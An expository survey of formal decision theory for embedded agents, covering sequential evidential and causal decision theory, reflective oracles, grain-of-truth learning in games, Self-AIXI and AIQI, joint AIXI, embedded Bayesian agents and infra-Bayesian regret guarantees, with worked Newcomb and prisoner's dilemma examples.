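AIXI never treats its own acts as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents that can do so. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s that can influence both the agent's acts and its percepts, such as whether the agent carries a parasite. For a single choice of act a, EDT weights the hidden states by P(s | a), and CDT weights them by P(s).

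In a sequence of choices, the agent has to decide how much of its own behaviour to count as evidence. EDT has two natural answers:

| Theory | Belief about the hidden state when predicting the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(s \| history, next act) |
| Policy-evidential | P(s \| history, entire policy from now on) |
| Causal | P(s \| history) |

Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that causal decision theory has only one extension, because intervening on the next act gives the same prediction as intervening on the entire policy. The predictions match because setting a later act from outside can't influence an earlier percept, and an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state.

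Action-evidential and policy-evidential decision theory give different answers in a variant of the smoking lesion problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have the parasite or not, and has a 0.5 chance of meeting a kitten, which infected people stroke with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Its policy is not to stroke any kitten it meets. An infected person strokes no kitten with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a healthy person with probability 0.9. Conditional on the policy, the probability of infection is therefore 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. A policy-evidential agent uses this lower probability before it has met any kitten, and in the example by Everitt and colleagues it doesn't go to the doctor. An action-evidential agent still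 gives infection a probability of 0.5 when it decides about the doctor, and it chooses to go.

A policy-evidential agent usually cannot make rain less likely by planning to act wildly out of character whenever it rains. The theory allows only plans that the agent would still carry out when the time came, and if it rained, the strange act would rarely be the best one.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also gives two sequential versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, a CDT agent signs, takes one box and leaves with $700,000. Agents following either form of EDT would take one box anyway, so they don't buy the contract. In the other version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both EDT agents refuse to look, even though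 it is free, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents and the predictor would have foreseen this. The CDT agent takes both boxes either way, so it is indifferent to looking.

CDT's recommendations also depend on which uncertainty the modeller puts into the hidden state. We can rewrite any model so that it has just one hidden state and all the uncertainty is chance in the environment. Every history of acts and percepts keeps its probability, so the recommendations of both evidential theories stay the same. CDT's recommendations, though, now match those of action-evidential theory. We therefore can't tell from a record of acts and percepts which model a CDT agent should use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter describe finding a general rule for choosing the model as an open problem.

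### An oracle that can toss a coin

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If both could predict perfectly, the first would match the second's choice and the second would avoid the first's, but the choices can't both match and differ. If each predicts by running the other's program, neither finishes.

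In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a number p and a program M that returns 0 or 1. The oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

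This exception removes the paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, the program would always return the opposite, making the answer wrong. But if the oracle answers 0 and 1 with equal probability, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to randomise. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such questions at once.

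An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose act 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and act 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(act 1) − u(act 0) + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is 0, so it takes act 0 and gets the $20. The method also works if working out the utilities involves other agents who are consulting the same oracle about this one. The agent needs no list of players, because the others are just parts of the program that describes its world.

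In matching pennies, this forces both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. If the first player favoured heads, the second would always choose tails, but then the first would always choose tails too, which is a contradiction. In general, these agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, but the theory does not specify which oracle they have.

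These agents follow causal decision theory (CDT). Each needs a program that describes what would happen if it took each act while the other agents' programs stayed the same. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent has such a program. Two identical agents therefore both defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### A grain of truth

Fallenstein's agents already know their world's program, but a learner has to discover how the other players behave while those players are learning about the learner. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeatedly play a known game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They assumed that each player's initial beliefs contain "a grain of truth", meaning that they assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

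This is realizability for a world that contains other learners, and it is hard to achieve. Suppose each player has a list of strategies that the other might use. The first player's best strategy, given her list, may not be on the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs and best strategy change, and his new best strategy may be missing from her list. Adding that strategy changes her beliefs, and so on.

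*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a list of every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The list includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the strategies on it, so it needs no additions. Bayesian players with such beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In matching pennies, if they care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing heads or tails with equal probability, although neither player has any reason to randomise for its own sake.

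The players may also have to learn what game they are playing, or even that there are other players. Ordinary Bayesian agents can fail at this because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous and never learn that it isn't. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. They prove that after enough time, each player is very probably using a strategy within ε of the best response to the others.

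Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers, but there is no general way to know how close a given guess is. AIXI's exact choices are not even limit-computable. The strongest assumption in these results is that all the players consult the same oracle. Players with different oracles could predict the same behavior differently, and then neither would have a grain of truth about the other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it might roughly describe members of a common culture.

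### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future acts. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts what it will do. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available act, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that act and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the act with the highest estimate. People often plan like this. The seller, for example, can decide to reject today's offer because she expects to negotiate well next month, without having worked out what she will say.

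Looking one step ahead in this way can eventually match full planning. The agent acts slightly better than its self-model predicted, the self-model learns to predict the better behaviour, and the agent then improves on that. But this works only if the self-model can learn the agent's true policy, so that policy must be among the agent's hypotheses about itself. Catt's paper assumed this without giving an example. Wyeth and colleagues supply one, using the same list of strategies as before.

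The original proof also needed technical assumptions about how well the agent predicts events it rarely encounters. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove these assumptions by making Self-AIXI choose an act at random with a small probability τ. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the maximum, where ε depends on τ. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no deterministic policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum in every environment.

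Kim and Lee also prove the result for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each act and takes the act with the highest prediction, but occasionally chooses at random. For AIQI to come within 0.1 of the maximum when future rewards shrink by 10% per step, their theorem allows at most one random choice per 1,000 steps on average. AIQI must learn from its own behaviour, because if it learns from someone else's, it may estimate how well an act turns out for that person and choose badly.

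These theorems compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent that destroyed its world by pressing a button to explore would still meet this standard, because nothing it could do afterwards would be better. The theorems also hold the environment's rule fixed, so they don't measure what the agent would have gained if other agents had predicted a different policy.

### One distribution for acts and percepts

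Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which seems to be the simplest way to combine them. Joint AIXI considers programs that generate the entire history, including its own acts. When it sees its own act, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that act, so it is a kind of action-evidential decision theorist.

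The joint distribution can fail in a very simple environment. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and its reward is the number it chose, so each percept copies the act before it. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of acts, the joint distribution never reliably gives the next percept a high probability, and the total probability it gives to the percepts so far falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this because one of its environments is the copying rule. That rule always gives the observed percepts probability 1, so the mixture's probability for them never falls below a fixed positive number.

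A program may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. For example, joint AIXI might give the correct percept a probability of 0.60, the wrong one 0.01, and the history ending there 0.39. Normalising divides the two percepts' probabilities by their sum, 0.61, which raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the agent learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes. They leave open whether the same holds for environments with real randomness, though they think it unlikely.

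The failure requires a sequence of acts that is chosen to defeat the predictor and that no program could produce. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it might choose such a sequence, but nobody has shown that it ever would. The theorem therefore explains why it would be difficult to prove that joint AIXI works, but leaves open whether it does. Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles is a better approach, because its hypotheses include its own acts. However, they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat changes to its own program.

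### Embedded Bayesian agents

In late 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* developed joint prediction into a theory of learning among several agents. Its hypotheses are universes, each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's acts and its percepts. Let ρ be the agent's mixture of universes, with weights it updates on its own acts as well as on its percepts. An embedded best response is a policy π that has the highest expected reward when the acts come from π and the percepts come from

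ρ(next percept | history, act).

The best response does not use the part of ρ that predicts the agent's own acts, but the act still changes the prediction of the percept in two ways. It may cause a different percept within a given universe, and it shifts weight towards universes in which the agent was likely to act that way.

The definition requires ρ to give every finite history a positive probability, a condition called a grain of uncertainty in the paper. Including one universe that behaves completely at random in the mixture is enough to meet it. The main learning theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture must give positive weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. If both conditions hold, the agent's predictions of its own acts and percepts converge to the true probabilities.

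The grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet here than for AIXI. Changing the agent's initial weights may change its behaviour, and therefore the true universe, so the mixture has to contain a universe that already includes an agent using that same mixture. The paper meets this condition with reflective oracles, and also with a new construction called a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that its own hypotheses can query.

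To see how cooperation arises, suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the hidden-minority problem. One agent gives probability s to the other's being a copy that will do whatever it does. Otherwise the other tosses a fair coin. The agent starts with no idea which act it will choose. If it cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (1 + s)/2, and if it defects, with probability (1 − s)/2. Cooperating is then worth

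2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s,

and defecting is worth

3 × (1 − s)/2 + 1 × (1 + s)/2 = 2 − s.

The agent should cooperate if s is above 1/2. With s = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

The paper measures this kind of link by the ratio of a universe's weight to the weight it would have if the agent's policy and its environment were independent. When s is 0.8, "both cooperate" has probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 under independence. If the ratio is 1 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The paper proves that a prior favouring short programs always contains such links on average, because one program that runs twice has a shorter description than two unrelated programs. An agent with this prior therefore starts with some reason to think that others resemble it. The strength of that reason depends on the prior, and the proof doesn't guarantee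 enough similarity for cooperation.

In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of this kind. Under further conditions, the agents also agree about what would happen if one of them acted differently.

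The word "subjective" matters because convergence covers only what actually happens. If two agents always cooperate, each learns that the other cooperates when it does, but its expectations about what would follow if it defected may still come from its prior. The theorems therefore don't establish that an agent's act is evidence about what its twin will do, though they do show that agents can believe this and continue to predict each other correctly.

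### Could the agent have learned its model?

All these models, like every standard discussion of Newcomb's problem, require beliefs about what follows from an act. Kosoy objects that a model of the world is meaningless without an account of how the agent could learn it. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent simply knows that the predictor is reliable and that the boxes are already filled, but a learner would have to discover this from experience.

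In iterated Newcomb, an agent faces the boxes every day and the predictor is never wrong. The agent gets $1,000,000 on days when it takes one box and $1,000 on days when it takes both. Every possible record of acts and rewards fits both the hypothesis that the agent's choice somehow fills the box and the hypothesis that someone predicts the choice and fills the box beforehand. CDT relies on the claim that an agent that took one box today would have earned $1,001,000 by taking both, but no record contains a day when that happens. Like the agent that tested promises, a learner therefore settles on one box without deciding which hypothesis is true.

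A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent could watch the predictor fill the box before choosing, and could choose by coin toss to test whether its choice has any influence. This is a good reply, but the test can mislead the agent. Suppose the predictor foresees what the agent intends but not how its coin will land. While the agent intends to take one box, the box is full, so on the few days when the coin makes it take both, it gets $1,001,000. It concludes that taking both is better and changes its policy. The box is then empty every day, and it gets $1,000. When the coin now makes it take one box, it gets nothing, which seems to confirm the new policy. The exploring security guard was misled in the same way. Learning therefore leads to one-boxing only if the predictor foresees exploration too, or if the agent evaluates policies instead of single acts.

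Kosoy's objection is strong against any theory that requires a causal graph or a table of what depends on what without explaining where the agent gets it. The objection has less force against the five-and-ten problem, where the agent already has the complete program of its world and still can't work out what to do.

### Guarantees from incomplete hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Kosoy's physicalism, does not assume realizability. It uses sets of distributions as hypotheses and evaluates each policy by its worst case. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent guesses a digit every day. On even days the digit is the same as the previous day's, and on odd days it comes from a process too complicated for the agent to model. Every complete hypothesis the agent can formulate is false, but the agent can consider the set of all distributions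 that follow the even-day rule, which includes the true one. By repeating the previous day's digit on even days, the agent is sure to be right at least half the time.

The guarantees concern regret. Let V(π, H) be the worst-case expected reward of policy π under hypothesis H. The regret of π is the highest value any policy could secure if the agent knew H, minus V(π, H). A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single method makes this regret shrink towards zero for every hypothesis in the class as the agent cares about a longer and longer future.

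If a finite class of hypotheses is learnable, an infra-Bayesian agent that gives each hypothesis H a positive weight w(H) will learn it. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest Σ w(H) · V(π, H), so its weighted total regret is no greater than that of a method that learns the class, and it shrinks to zero. Since no regret is negative, the regret for each hypothesis is at most the total divided by the hypothesis's weight, so it shrinks to zero too. For example, if the total is 0.01 and a hypothesis has weight 1/4, its regret is at most 0.04. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and if the true environment is in one of them, the agent eventually gets nearly as much as it could have guaranteed by knowing that set from the start, or more.

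The theory can also represent a predictor. The hypothesis for Newcomb's problem contains one environment for each prediction, and promises an infinite reward if the agent's choice proves the prediction wrong:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The infinite reward ensures that the worst case is never one in which the predictor is wrong, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The agent doesn't expect to receive the infinite reward. A two-boxer will object that this builds the one-boxer's conclusion into the table. But in iterated Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the agent can try both acts any number of times without finding evidence against the table.

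The value of a guarantee depends on the hypothesis behind it. If the hypothesis allows anything to happen, every policy may have the same worst case. Traps also make some classes of hypotheses unlearnable. For example, if one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and the agent has no information about which, no method can have low regret under both hypotheses.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski replied that the conditions under which an infra-Bayesian agent can learn were still largely unknown. Kosoy agreed that they needed work, but thought the absence of traps was roughly sufficient for learning. Her example was a finite set of hypotheses about a world that restarts each episode, where a standard algorithm for repeated gambles is enough to learn.

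Demski's other reply is that a real solution to the troll's bridge must come from an agent that is certain of whatever it can prove, and infra-Bayesian agents don't have to be. Kosoy asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly for this reason. Demski answered that nobody had yet stated the problem in a form that would test such an agent, and that he was not predicting a failure. He sees infra-Bayesianism and logical induction as extending ordinary Bayesian reasoning in different directions, and thinks a full account would need both.

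| Model | What it assumes | What follows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | a fixed boundary between agent and world | highest expected reward under its own prior | it can't consider a world containing AIXI, and another prior can rank it near the bottom |
| Sequential EDT and CDT | a correct model of the hidden state, acts and percepts | EDT has two extensions, CDT one | a rule for deciding what belongs in the hidden state |
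| Agents with reflective oracles | one oracle shared by everyone | Nash equilibrium, and approximate best responses between learners | a reason for sharing the oracle, and limits on computation |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | a grain of truth about itself and its world | nearly the highest future reward, eventually | protection from irreversible mistakes |
| Joint AIXI | one distribution over acts and percepts | when normalised, it learns deterministic environments under any acts | results for random environments and for the acts it would actually choose |
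| Embedded Bayesian agents | grains of truth and of uncertainty | accurate predictions, and equilibria that can include cooperation between twins | evidence about acts they never take |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | the true environment lies in one of a learnable class of sets | regret that shrinks to zero | general conditions for learnability, and an account of logical reasoning |
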